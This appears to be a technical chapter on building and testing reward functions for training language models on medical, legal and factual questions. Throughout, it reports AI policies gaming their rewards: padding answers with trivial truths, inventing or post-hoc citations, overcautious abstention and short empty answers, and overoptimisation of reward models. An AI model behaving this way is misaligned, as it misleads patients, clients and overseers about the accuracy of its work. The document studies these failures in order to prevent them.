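Granite, by contrast, abstained on only 0.03% of open-ended mathematics questions before training, so GRPO had almost no abstentions to reinforce, and after training it never abstained. When Jha and colleagues first trained it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know", and then applied GRPO, wrong answers fell from 54% before any training to 26%, but right answers also fell, from 46% to 35%.

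### Adapting the reward to what the model knows

KARL uses the group of answers to estimate whether the policy can answer a question. If at least one answer in the group is right, right answers get +1, and wrong answers and abstentions both get −1. If none is right, abstentions get +1 and wrong answers get −1. This estimate changes as the policy learns, so nobody has to label questions as answerable in advance.

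Training has two stages. In the first, part of the data uses a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for everything else. Groups without a right answer then have no effect, so they don't push the policy toward abstaining. The rest of the data uses the adaptive reward, so that the policy keeps its ability to abstain. The second stage uses the adaptive reward for all questions.

Gao and colleagues trained on general questions and also tested on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. The last three columns convert their results for Llama-3.1-8B into points per 100 questions under different penalties.

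| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | c = 1 | c = 3 | c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 43.9% | 0.3% | 11.9 | −75.9 | −339.3 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 66.0% | 34.0% | 0.0% | 32.0 | −36.0 | −240.0 |
| TruthRL | 39.0% | 4.0% | 57.0% | 35.0 | 27.0 | 3.0 |
| KARL | 57.7% | 9.5% | 32.8% | 48.2 | 29.2 | −27.8 |

Gao and colleagues describe TruthRL as too cautious. KARL is clearly better when the penalty is 1, but TruthRL's caution is an advantage when the penalty is 9. On the general questions, TruthRL already overtakes KARL at a penalty of about 1.5.

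KARL's rule for which questions count as known explains part of this. A question counts as known if the policy gets it right in at least one of eight attempts, and the reward then penalizes abstaining as much as a wrong answer. For a drug question that the policy gets right 12% of the time, the reward should instead favor abstaining over answering. A developer could count a question as known only if the share of right answers exceeds c / (1 + c), but Gao and colleagues did not test this variant.

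Zhang and colleagues instead measure the model's success rate on each question before this stage of training. The basic reward for abstaining is

1 − p^γ

where p is the earlier success rate, with a minimum of 0.05, and γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. If p is 0.3, abstaining earns 0.7 when γ is 1, but only about 0.21 when γ is 0.2. The program lowers this reward when the policy abstains more often than expected across a batch of questions, and raises it when the policy abstains too rarely.

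The method worked best when the model had first learned to search from 5,000 examples produced by a stronger model. When abstaining earned no reward, this model got 55.2% right and 43.6% wrong. Training with γ = 0.2 cut wrong answers to 27.9% and lowered accuracy only to 52.9%. The method also produced fewer wrong answers than a fixed reward at almost the same accuracy. With γ = 0.5, the model got 48.4% right and 21.0% wrong, compared with 48.8% right and 27.3% wrong with a fixed reward of 0.2.

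The setting that Zhang and colleagues prefer, γ = 0.2, still encourages too much guessing for most professional advice. Leaving aside the adjustment for each batch, it favors answering over "I don't know" when the chance of success exceeds about 25%, the same threshold as a penalty of a third of a point for a wrong answer. Even γ = 1 raises the threshold to only 50%.

Raising the threshold may not be enough either, because the trained model may still answer when abstaining would earn a higher expected reward. When Zhang and colleagues raised the fixed reward for abstaining from 0.6 to 0.8, the threshold rose from 60% to 80%, but abstentions rose only from 42.1% to 44.1%. The share of attempted answers that were right stayed at about 75%, even though the model should have answered only when it had more than an 80% chance of being right. Developers should therefore measure how often the trained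 model is right when it answers, separately for each class of harm.

### Professional questions are rarely this simple

Almost all of these tests use multiple-choice questions or short factual questions with one known answer. The models in the training experiments had 2 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may judge their own knowledge better. None of these experiments used legal questions or penalties set by experts.

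Professionals can also do more than answer or decline. A pharmacist who doesn't know a child's weight asks for it, and a lawyer who is sure of the rule but not of the deadline may state the rule and say that the deadline is uncertain. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories leave out hedging, omitted details and clarifying questions. A developer could give a useful question a higher payoff than a bare "I don't know", but the judge would have to recognise when the question was necessary. Otherwise the policy could earn the reward by asking for details it already has.

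Penalizing an answer as a whole can work badly when the answer is long. If an answer makes 20 independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the whole answer is free of errors only 36% of the time. Even a penalty of 1 for an answer with any error would teach the policy to say nothing, although on average 19 of the 20 claims are true.

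## Penalising false claims in long answers

A reward for long answers can check each claim separately, so that an answer with one false claim in twenty loses less reward than an answer with ten. Rubrics alone don't check every claim, because they cover only the points their writers thought of. They can also encourage a model to make things up. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model from the Chinese company Baichuan, describes how a policy that already meets the common criteria gains the last few points by adding rarer clinical details, which increases the risk of hallucination.

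### Checking an answer claim by claim

Suppose an answer about knee pain contains the sentence "Paracetamol is the first choice, and adults can take up to 4 g of it a day". A typical checker works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims. Each claim states one fact and makes sense on its own, so the second half of the sentence becomes "Adults can take up to 4 g of paracetamol a day".
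2. A search program retrieves evidence for each claim, either from documents that came with the question or from guidelines, statutes and other trusted sources.
3. A judge compares the claim with the evidence and labels it supported, contradicted or unverifiable.
4. A formula combines the labels into a reward.

Errors can enter at every step of the check. Baichuan's developers found GPT-5 too slow to split answers into claims during training, so they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate it. The smaller model extracted 73% of the claims that GPT-5 did, and the rest went unchecked.

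Searching is also slow, because one round of training can produce thousands of claims. The developers stored the verdicts and reused them for claims with the same or similar meaning, which cut searches by about 85%. *Baichuan-M3* acknowledges that this method can treat two claims with slightly different doses as the same. A developer can prevent that error by reusing a verdict only when all the numbers match.

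### True claims that the evidence doesn't contain

In expert fields, a claim can be true even if a search finds nothing to support it. A hospital may follow an unpublished protocol, and lawyers may know how a local court handles late filings even if no document describes the practice. The right penalty for an unverifiable claim depends on the task.

If the policy must answer from supplied documents, an unsupported claim breaks the instructions even if it is true, so the reward should penalise it as heavily as a contradicted one. For open questions, the same penalty would teach the policy to withhold specialist knowledge. Baichuan's training reward nevertheless penalises unsupported and contradicted claims equally, while its evaluation counts an unverifiable claim as half an error.

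Removing the penalty is also risky, because many invented claims cannot be verified. No document contradicts an invented trial, because no document mentions it. Citations therefore need their own rule. If a database contains every reported case from a court, a citation missing from it is almost certainly invented.

For other unverifiable claims, experts can check a sample. If 20 out of 100 are false, a penalty of 0.2 for each unverifiable claim equals the average penalty that a perfect checker would give. The experts should repeat this check during training, because a lower penalty increases the policy's incentive to make such claims, and the share that are false may rise. Developers can add confirmed claims to the evidence and date them, so that they can be removed when the standard changes.

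### Why a simple error rate fails

The obvious way to combine the labels is to penalise the share of claims that are false. A policy can lower that share without correcting anything:

| Answer | Share of false claims | Number of false claims | Free of false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten claims, two of them false | 20% | 2 | no |
| The same answer with thirty trivial truths added | 5% | 2 | no |
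| Three claims, all true | 0% | 0 | yes |

The padded answer is as dangerous as the original and takes longer to read, but its penalty is a quarter as large. *Baichuan-M3* calls this dilution. Penalising the number of false claims prevents it, since both answers then receive the same penalty.

The last answer scores best on all three measures, even if it leaves out most of what the patient needs to know. The Baichuan report calls this second form of reward hacking conservatism, in which the policy shortens its answers and stops attempting complex reasoning under a strict penalty.

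Awarding points for true claims counteracts this. If each true claim earns 1 point and each false one loses c points, the policy gains by including any claim whose chance of being true exceeds the threshold from the previous section. But this also rewards trivial truths, unless a judge counts only the claims that help answer the question.

### A penalty that grows with the task score

Baichuan's remedy keeps the error rate but changes how the program calculates and applies it. The program first merges claims that say nearly the same thing, so that repeating a truth in other words doesn't help. It then gives each remaining claim a weight, which is its similarity to the sentence in the answer that it matches best:

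error rate = weight of contradicted and unverifiable claims / weight of all claims

The total reward is

task score − λ × error rate, where λ = sigmoid(50 × (task score − 0.85))

The task score is the answer's rubric score, from 0 to 1. At a task score of 0.75, λ is less than 0.01, so false claims are barely penalised. λ rises to 0.5 at a task score of 0.85 and 0.99 at 0.95. The policy can therefore first learn to reason, and the penalty takes effect as its answers improve.

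Baichuan's tests support the overall method. It reduced the share of contradicted claims from 4.7% to 2.5% and of unverifiable claims from 3.6% to 2.1%, while the model's HealthBench score fell from 66.2 to 65.1. A fixed penalty reduced false claims by a similar amount but lowered the HealthBench score much more. The evaluation may miss some of the same errors as the training checker because it used the same kind of checker, although GPT-5 split the answers into claims and every claim got a fresh search.

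The formulas also have weaknesses that these averages can hide. A trivial true claim that has its own sentence closely matches that sentence, so it receives nearly full weight. Adding thirty different claims of this kind would still reduce the error rate from 20% to about 5%. The weights also don't reflect harm, so a wrong dose counts no more than a wrong date.

Because λ depends on each answer's own score, a weak answer can receive almost no penalty for a dangerous falsehood. The reward can also fall as the task score rises. With an error rate of 20%, an answer with a task score of 0.80 receives 0.785, while one with a task score of 0.90 receives only 0.715. This can happen whenever the error rate exceeds 8%. A developer could avoid both problems by basing λ on the policy's average score over many questions, which would still delay the penalty until the policy is competent.

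### Precision, detail and relevance

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta (2025) studied what happens when a model is rewarded for precision, the share of its claims that the evidence supports. They used VeriScore, an existing checker that verifies claims through Google searches, and reduced its time per answer from two minutes to less than five seconds.

They expected precision alone to produce short answers, because one correct fact is much easier to write than fifty. Rewarding detail as well leaves another loophole. Asked who Leon Wildes is, a model in an early experiment replied that he is an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Their reward therefore has three parts:

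reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × ln(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference model's answer, otherwise 0)

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. The first part measures precision, the second measures detail, and the third measures relevance and general quality. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with different combinations of these parts and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The last column shows how a judge rated the trained model's answers against those of the original model.

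| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

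In this experiment, rewarding precision alone made the answers less relevant but not less detailed. One likely reason is the "+1" in the first part, which the researchers added to avoid dividing by zero. With it, a single true claim scores only 0.5, while ten true claims score 0.91 and fifty score 0.98, so very short answers lose points.

Adding the detail reward without the relevance reward gave the highest precision, but the answers were the worst. The policy had added general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. A developer who measured only precision and the number of supported claims would have chosen this version.

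The version that rewards only precision and relevance produced the paper's main results, a gain of 23.1 percentage points in precision and 23% more supported claims. With λ = 0.1, doubling the number of supported claims adds about 0.07 to the reward, nearly as much as the 0.1 for winning the comparison, which helps explain why padding returned.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality*, accepted in 2026 by the machine-learning conference ICML, uses six test sets, none of them specifically medical or legal. The best balanced model still makes about 11 unsupported claims per answer, far too many for advice that a patient or client will act on.

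### Rewarding only answers without contradictions

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) use a binary reward that gives an answer 1 if a judge finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The judge, Qwen3-32B, reads the whole answer and eight retrieved passages at once instead of splitting the answer into claims, which makes training two to four times faster.

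An answer that contains an error gets a reward of 0, and adding true statements doesn't raise it. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with this reward and compared it with a VeriScore reward, which gives partial credit. AlpacaEval tests general answer quality.

| Reward | Unsupported claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
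| Binary | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The binary reward cut the hallucination rate in long answers by 39.3%, and VeriScore cut it almost as much. The two differed more in general quality, because VeriScore's partial credit encouraged vague statements that were easy to support. In biographies, the binary reward reduced the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

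However, this reward gives the policy no reason to be informative. "I don't know" scores 1, the same as a correct answer, so by the rule in the previous section the policy should answer only when it is certain. The KL penalty must keep it answering in other cases. In one experiment, setting the penalty's coefficient β to 0.001 led to very short, uninformative answers, and raising it to 0.003 prevented this.

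When a binary reward gives 0 to any answer with a flagged claim, a true answer is more likely to score 0 by mistake the more claims it makes. If a checker wrongly flags 2% of true claims and its errors are independent, an entirely true answer with twenty claims has a 67% chance (0.98^20) of passing, so about a third of these answers score 0.

| False alarms per true claim | 5 claims | 20 claims | 50 claims |
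|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% fail | 18% fail | 39% fail |
| 2% | 10% fail | 33% fail | 64% fail |
| 5% | 23% fail | 64% fail | 92% fail |

The policy can raise its expected reward from 0.67 to 0.90 by cutting an entirely true answer from twenty claims to five. If the penalty were the error rate instead, the same checker would lower the reward for either answer by only 0.02 on average. These illustrative figures assume that the checker judges each claim separately. The judge that Chen, Asai and colleagues used reads the whole answer at once, so its errors may not accumulate in this way, but it still has more chances to report a false contradiction in a longer answer.

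Because the judge checks only for contradictions, it can also pass an invented trial or court case. A binary reward of this kind therefore still needs the separate rule for citations.

### Right answers with invented support

A correct final answer can come with false claims about the evidence. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, give the example of a model's answer that contains the right heart drug recommendation but gives a trial's reduction in events as 38% instead of 14%. A doctor who believes the higher figure may monitor the patient less closely.

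They trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B that searches guidelines, drug data and medical abstracts, writes a summary with citations and then answers an exam question. Rewarding mainly the final answer, with no reward for supported claims, raised accuracy from 69.6% to 74.6%. But the share of claims that were uncited or not supported by their citations also rose, from 16.5% to 31.8%. They call this confident hallucination.

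To test whether the model used its sources, researchers replaced the retrieved documents with irrelevant ones. Accuracy fell by only 5 points, which suggests that the model mostly answered from memory and added the citations afterwards.

Their remedy is a gate on faithfulness:

reward = accuracy × gate + 0.5 × faithfulness + 0.2 × search relevance − 0.1 × share of search budget used

Accuracy is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A small model estimates the probability that each claim follows from the documents it cites. If every claim scores above 0.7, the gate is 1 and faithfulness is the average of these scores. Otherwise, the gate is 0 and faithfulness is −0.5.

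Suppose all the searches were relevant and used half the budget. A correct answer whose claims average 0.9 receives 1.60, but it receives −0.10 if it has one unsupported claim. A wrong answer with full support receives 0.60. Like Franzone and colleagues' rule for legal pairs, this reward therefore ranks a well-supported wrong answer above a correct answer with one unsupported claim. That order makes sense when a professional will check the sources before acting, but it is harder to defend when a patient will follow the advice without checking.

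With the full reward, unsupported claims fell to 4.7% and accuracy was 75.1%. Removing the gate but keeping the faithfulness score left 12.8% of claims unsupported. Replacing the documents with irrelevant ones now lowered accuracy by 17 points, so the model depended much more on what it found. Two physicians checked 300 claims and confirmed the large difference between the two models.

The gate requires every claim to pass, so here too a false alarm becomes more likely as the number of claims grows. On 200 test pairs, 87.5% of the claims the checker flagged were unsupported, and it caught 84.2% of all unsupported claims. If half of the pairs contained supported claims, the checker wrongly flagged about 12% of those, and a summary of five supported claims would fail 47% of the time. Training succeeded anyway, perhaps because the policy learned to write claims the checker could easily match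 to a source.

The check also covers only whether the cited documents support a claim, so a policy that accurately repeats an outdated guideline passes.

### A learned honesty reward

*QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an honesty reward for QuarkMed, Alibaba's medical model, that is learned from examples and doesn't involve looking up claims. The researchers first used examples that people had checked to train a language model to reason about an answer's accuracy and score it. This model then scored several answers to each question, and the researchers used the scores to form preference pairs. They combined these with pairs labelled by people and trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on them. Answers with wrong or unclear scores went back to the annotators, and the cycle started again.

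Once trained, such a model doesn't search for evidence or split answers into claims, so it takes far less compute to run than a claim-level checker. It can also learn from experts' judgements on questions that no document settles. But its single score doesn't show which claim is false. And because it can detect an error such as a wrong dose only from what it learned in training, it is least reliable on the rare facts that policies are most likely to invent.

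Li and colleagues report an honesty score of 2.40 out of 3 after training with GRPO and 2.16 with DPO. These scores compare two training algorithms, so they don't show how much the honesty reward contributed. A cautious way to use a learned honesty reward is to apply it only to claims that a search can neither confirm nor refute, and to score the rest against the evidence.

### Choosing a penalty

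| Penalty | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share of false claims | Long answers, an unreliable checker, errors that do little harm | Padding with trivial truths |
| Number of false claims | Long answers in which each error does similar harm | Leaving out useful claims |
| Gate on selected claims | A few claims where a single error does serious harm | False alarms that erase the whole reward |
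| Binary reward for the whole answer | Short answers and a very accurate checker | Short or empty answers |

With a binary reward, the share of true answers that fail is roughly the number of claims multiplied by the checker's false alarm rate, as long as the result is small. If a developer can accept 10% of true answers failing, a checker with a 2% false alarm rate is good enough for answers of about five claims.

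Measuring how often a checker wrongly flags true claims takes a fair amount of expert time. If it flags 6 out of 300 claims that experts have confirmed, the true rate could be from about 1% to 4%. At those rates, between 18% and 56% of entirely true twenty-claim answers would fail. A developer who can't collect a larger sample should avoid a binary reward for long answers.

Most professional answers mix dangerous and harmless claims, so a combination will usually work better than any single penalty. In a legal memo with twenty claims, the gate might cover only the filing deadline, the existence of the main precedent and the court that has jurisdiction. With a 2% false alarm rate per claim, those three checks would reject 6% of entirely true memos, compared with 33% if the gate covered all twenty. The other seventeen claims could each carry a fixed penalty if false. A rubric could also reward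 the memo for covering the issues that matter to the client, so that the policy can't avoid the penalties by leaving those issues out.

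## Testing the reward before training on it

Developers can find many faults in a reward before they train a model on it. The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most work, so a reward that fails early takes little of the experts' time. They apply to any reward that gives an answer a numerical score, whether it comes from a reward model or a rubric judge.

### Held-out expert pairs

In the basic test, experts label preference pairs that are not used to train the reward model, and the developer counts how often the model scores the preferred answer higher. All pairs about one question should go into the same set, either training or test.

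The result has a sampling error. The 95% margin is

1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of pairs)

An accuracy of 80% on 300 pairs is uncertain by about 4.5 points either way, and halving that margin takes 1,200 pairs. The margin is wider if several pairs share a question. To compare two rewards on the same pairs, developers should look at the pairs on which they differ. If there are 40 of these and one reward is right on 25, its lead could easily be due to chance.

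The test should use answers from the policy that the reward will train. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model on pairs of answers written by the policy and another on pairs from a public dataset. They used a strong existing reward model in place of human judgement.

| Training pairs | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
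|---|---|---|
| Written by the policy | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| From the public dataset | 58.7% | 76.2% |

Razin and colleagues found that reward models with the second model's profile worked poorly for training other models and tended to cause reward hacking. A developer who tested only on public pairs would still choose the second model.

Developers can use the same pairs to check whether the size of a score gap predicts how often experts prefer the higher-scoring answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends comparing a reward model's predicted probabilities with people's actual choices. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, experts should prefer the higher-scoring answer in about 75% of pairs with a gap of 1.1. If they prefer it in only 60%, the model's score gaps are too large, and its score will carry too much weight when a developer adds it to others.

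### Accuracy by type of error

Average accuracy can hide a serious weakness. If a dangerous dose determines which answer is better in 2% of the pairs, a test of 300 pairs contains only six such cases, and a reward model that gets all six wrong can still score 98%. Getting all six right also proves little, because a reward model that fails on a third of such cases would get all six right about 9% of the time.

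Rare dangerous errors therefore need their own test set. If a reward makes no mistakes on n independent cases, we can say with 95% confidence that its true error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it misses fewer than 1% of dangerous doses therefore takes about 300 such cases without a miss. Collecting that many from ordinary answers would take too long, so experts can insert the errors into good answers and add any real ones they have found. The set also needs safe answers that look similar, such as a recommendation of ibuprofen to a patient who doesn't take warfarin. Otherwise a reward could pass by marking down every mention of ibuprofen.

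For more common errors, such as a missing deadline or an unsupported citation, 100 pairs per type give a margin of error of about 8 percentage points when accuracy is 80%. That is enough to find a type on which the reward does no better than chance.

### Edited pairs

Two natural answers usually differ in many ways, so a correct ranking doesn't show what the reward responded to. Edited pairs isolate the cause. The developer takes an answer that an expert has approved and makes two kinds of copy:

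- In a fact edit, one detail becomes wrong and everything else stays the same. A dose of 10 mg becomes 100 mg, or "the court must" becomes "the court may".
- In a style edit, the facts stay the same but the answer gains headings, a more confident tone or extra words that add nothing.

Pan and colleagues argue that a small change of wording should change the score noticeably if it alters the facts. The size of the score change matters as well as its direction. Suppose a wrong dose lowers the score by 0.4, while headings and a confident tone raise it by 0.9. The reward model would pass every test that changes only the facts, because the correct version would always score higher. But a polished answer with the wrong dose would score 0.5 higher than a plain answer with the right one. Developers should therefore compare the sizes of the two effects and also test answers that combine both edits.

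Public benchmarks contain similar tests for general subjects. *RM-Bench* (2024) covers subtle errors and style, and reward models that do well on it also pick better answers to maths and coding questions. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward does well on these if every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the differences among the correct ones.

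For their factuality questions, Malik and colleagues prompted language models to make subtle errors in some answers. Two other models judged the answers, and the researchers kept only those on which the two judgments matched. In medicine or law, both models can make the same mistake, so an expert should check each deliberate error. In long answers, the errors should appear in different places. The 2026 survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes a benchmark that tests whether the length of an answer and the position of an error affect the score.

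### A blind trial with the best of 16 answers

The last test checks whether experts prefer the answers that the reward scores highest. The untrained policy writes 16 answers to each of 100 new questions, and the reward scores them. For each question, experts compare the highest-scoring answer with one chosen at random from the same 16, without knowing which is which. If they prefer the highest-scoring answer on 62 questions, the margin of error is 9.5 points, so the reward probably does better than chance, though perhaps only slightly.

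Automatic scoring is a poor substitute for the experts here. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling conversations, also selects the best of 16 replies, but it measures their similarity to a counsellor's reference reply. A good reply that takes a different approach would score badly.

Experts should also mark the errors in the selected answers, because an answer with a high score can still contain errors. Xie and colleagues checked 1,000 solutions to maths problems step by step before training on them. In solutions with the right final answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and rewarding the final answer would have reinforced those steps. In solutions with the wrong final answer, 49.9% of the steps were right.

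### What public benchmarks predict

Developers who want to use an existing reward model often start with its benchmark score. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts on factuality, precise instructions, maths, safety, relevance and questions with several right answers. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. The best model in the RewardBench 2 paper scored 84.1%.

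Malik and colleagues tested how well these scores predict a reward model's performance in two uses. The first was picking the best of 16 answers, where scores correlated strongly with performance (0.87 across 113 reward models). The second was training a policy with PPO, an older relative of GRPO, which they did with each of 17 reward models. Low-scoring reward models led to worse policies, but those that scored anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% led to similarly good ones.

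Some of the highest-scoring reward models failed to improve the policy. This happened mainly when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, but results also fell when the two were trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a successful reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

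Other studies find that benchmarks predict training results poorly. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among the top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training. In *R-Align* (2026), two judges scored similarly on three benchmarks, but a policy trained with one kept improving while a policy trained with the other collapsed. The training reward rose for both. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) predicts training results better than the two benchmarks it was compared with, but the rank correlation is only 0.37.

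None of these experiments trained a medical or legal model. A public benchmark score can help a developer reject a bad reward model, but it can't replace a test on the project's own questions.

### Why an accurate reward can teach slowly

Razin and colleagues explain part of this mismatch. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on how far apart they are. If a reward model gives four answers of very different quality scores of 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79, the policy has little to learn from, even if the order is correct.

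They measure this with reward variance, the average squared distance between the scores of the policy's answers to a question and their mean. They prove that as the variance shrinks, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to 1 / variance^(1/3), so dividing the variance by 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold.

In their main experiment, they took the model that stood in for human judgement and moved its scores closer together without changing their order. The resulting reward still ranked every pair of answers correctly, but it improved the policy more slowly than reward models that ranked only about 59% to 66% of the policy's answer pairs correctly. Across six reward models, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the true improvement after one pass through the data, while accuracy on the policy's answers had a correlation of −0.28. The average of variance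 and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

One of the six rewards was the artificially squeezed one, so the negative figure doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. The less accurate rewards also stopped helping sooner, so accuracy matters more as training continues. The experiment used an algorithm that leaves out standard GRPO's division by the standard deviation. That division should offset a small spread, but it also magnifies noise. A useful check is to compare the spread of scores across different answers to one question with the spread across style edits of a single answer. If the two spreads are similar, GRPO will mostly amplify noise.

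In a follow-up from the same group, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, argue that some ranking errors do no harm. If the policy's average score is 0.5 and the reward gives a good answer 0.2 and a bad one 0.3, the order is wrong, but neither answer becomes more likely. Their harm-aware accuracy ignores such errors and counts a pair as correct when

score of the rejected answer < the larger of (score of the preferred answer, policy's average score)

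One study trained four small policies with 13 reward models each. A new measure usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. No single measure yet reliably predicts which reward model will train the best policy.

Shang and colleagues also show why developers should measure how often the untrained policy meets each criterion. They gave a policy two instructions per prompt and half a point for following each. When one instruction was much easier to follow, the policy sometimes learned only that one, but it could learn both when it was rewarded only for following both. This all-or-nothing reward is not a general remedy, because it has the same drawback as a gate when every answer fails.

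### How judges compare with experts

If the reward comes from a rubric judge, experts should check its verdicts on individual criteria. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans, using criteria that a language model had extracted from published papers. In a 225-hour study, machine-learning experts assessed plans for 100 research goals, with three experts per goal. The researchers compared the experts' majority verdicts with those of three judges, using plans from the model before and after training.

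| Judge | Agreement when experts say "met" | Agreement when experts say "not met" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 22–29% | 95–98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31–34% | 96–98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46–49% | 89–91% |

The judges almost always agreed with the experts that a criterion was not met, but they rejected most of the criteria that the experts considered met. Part of this gap comes from different standards. The experts tended to accept a criterion if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. The judges had instructions to reject it if the relevant part of the plan broke any of seven general rules, for example by being vague or needlessly expensive.

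This asymmetry compresses the reward. Suppose a judge confirms 30% of met criteria and wrongly passes 5% of unmet ones. The average reward is then

0.05 + 0.25 × true share of criteria met

An answer that meets eight of ten criteria gets 0.25 on average, and one that meets six gets 0.20. If the judge's errors are independent, the better answer scores higher only half the time, ties 21% of the time and scores lower 29% of the time. GRPO can restore the scale of the rewards but can't remove this noise.

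A strict judge also limits how large the penalty for wrong answers can be. If the judge rejects 70% of right answers, the penalty has to stay below about 0.43, or a model would score higher by not answering, even when it is right. For a criterion that describes an error, "met" means that the error is present. A judge that wrongly rejects these criteria just as often would miss most errors, so developers need to test positive and negative criteria separately.

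The errors may not be independent. A judge that marks a criterion as met only when the answer covers it in great detail rewards extra detail. Experts preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons overall, but found them more feasible in only 36% and clearer in 44%. Goel and colleagues attribute the plans' added complexity to the model that graded them during training, which was poor at judging cost and effort. That model was not one of the three judges in the table.

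Raw agreement can also make a judge look better than it is. GPT-5 Thinking agreed with the experts' majority on which plan was better in 75% of cases. But if there were no ties, the reported figures imply that the majority favoured the trained model on about 81 of the 100 goals, so a judge that always chose that model would have agreed more often. Kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.44 for GPT-5 Thinking, 0.27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.08 for Claude Sonnet 4.

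### The expert ceiling

The rate at which experts agree with each other limits how accurate their labels can show a reward model to be. If two experts choose the same answer in 75% of pairs, a reward model that matches one of them 75% of the time predicts that expert's choices as well as the other expert does.

A reward model can agree with an expert more often than other experts do, but such a score is hard to interpret. If experts agree with each other on 75% of pairs and their errors are independent, each is right about 85% of the time, so a flawless reward model would match one expert's labels on about 85% of pairs. A model that had learned a bias the experts share, such as a preference for long answers, could reach the same score.

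In Goel and colleagues' study, all three experts preferred the same plan for only 33 of the 100 goals. If each verdict had independently favoured the trained model 70% of the time, the experts would have been unanimous on about 37. The study is therefore good evidence that the trained model is better on average, but the label for any one goal is a weak test of a judge.

Testing only on pairs where all the experts agree raises the highest accuracy a reward model can reach, but it leaves out the difficult cases, so developers should report accuracy on both these pairs and the full set. Pairs made by changing a fact in one version largely avoid the problem of expert disagreement, because the developer knows which version is wrong.

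### Setting pass marks

Developers should set the pass marks before they see the results and require the lower end of the margin of error to meet them. With 300 pairs, a pass mark of 75% then requires a measured accuracy of about 80%.

| Test | Fault it reveals | How to set the pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out expert pairs | Poor ranking of the policy's answers | Clearly above a simple rule such as "pick the longer answer", and close to the agreement between two experts |
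| Pairs grouped by type of error | A weakness that the average hides | Clearly above 50% for every type |
| Dangerous errors | Missed harm | The miss rate that experts will tolerate; for 1%, about 300 cases without a miss |
| Safe answers that resemble dangerous ones | False alarms | The share of good answers the project can afford to lose |
| Fact edits | Fluent errors that keep a high score | As many edits caught as by an expert who checks the source |
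| Style edits | Reward for polish or length | A gap much smaller than the one from fact edits |
| Spread of scores per question | Too little signal for training | Clearly wider than the spread across style edits of one answer |
| Judge's verdicts against experts' | A judge that is too strict or too lenient | Agreement on met and unmet criteria, each close to a second expert's |
| Best of 16, judged blind | High scores for answers that experts don't want | A win rate whose lower end is above 50%, with no more dangerous errors than in random answers |

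## Reward hacking of preference models during training

A reward model can pass all of these tests and still fail in training, because they use answers that the policy generated before training. After a few hundred training steps, the policy's answers may be unlike any that the experts compared. Liu and colleagues report that many reward models become less reliable when the subject, difficulty or format changes.

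Suppose experts compared pairs of medical answers, and the better answer usually had two or three warnings while the worse one had none. The reward model may learn that more warnings are better, a rule that ranks every pair in the test set correctly. Training then produces answers with twelve warnings, which get the highest scores even though a patient can't find the important one.

### Quality rises and then falls

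Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured reward hacking in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of its comparisons, then optimised answers against the smaller models. As optimisation continued, the scores from the smaller models kept rising, while the score from the large model, their measure of true quality, rose at first and then fell.

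Two formulas fit the curves:

quality when picking the best of n answers = d × (α − β × d)

quality in reinforcement learning = d × (α − β × ln d)

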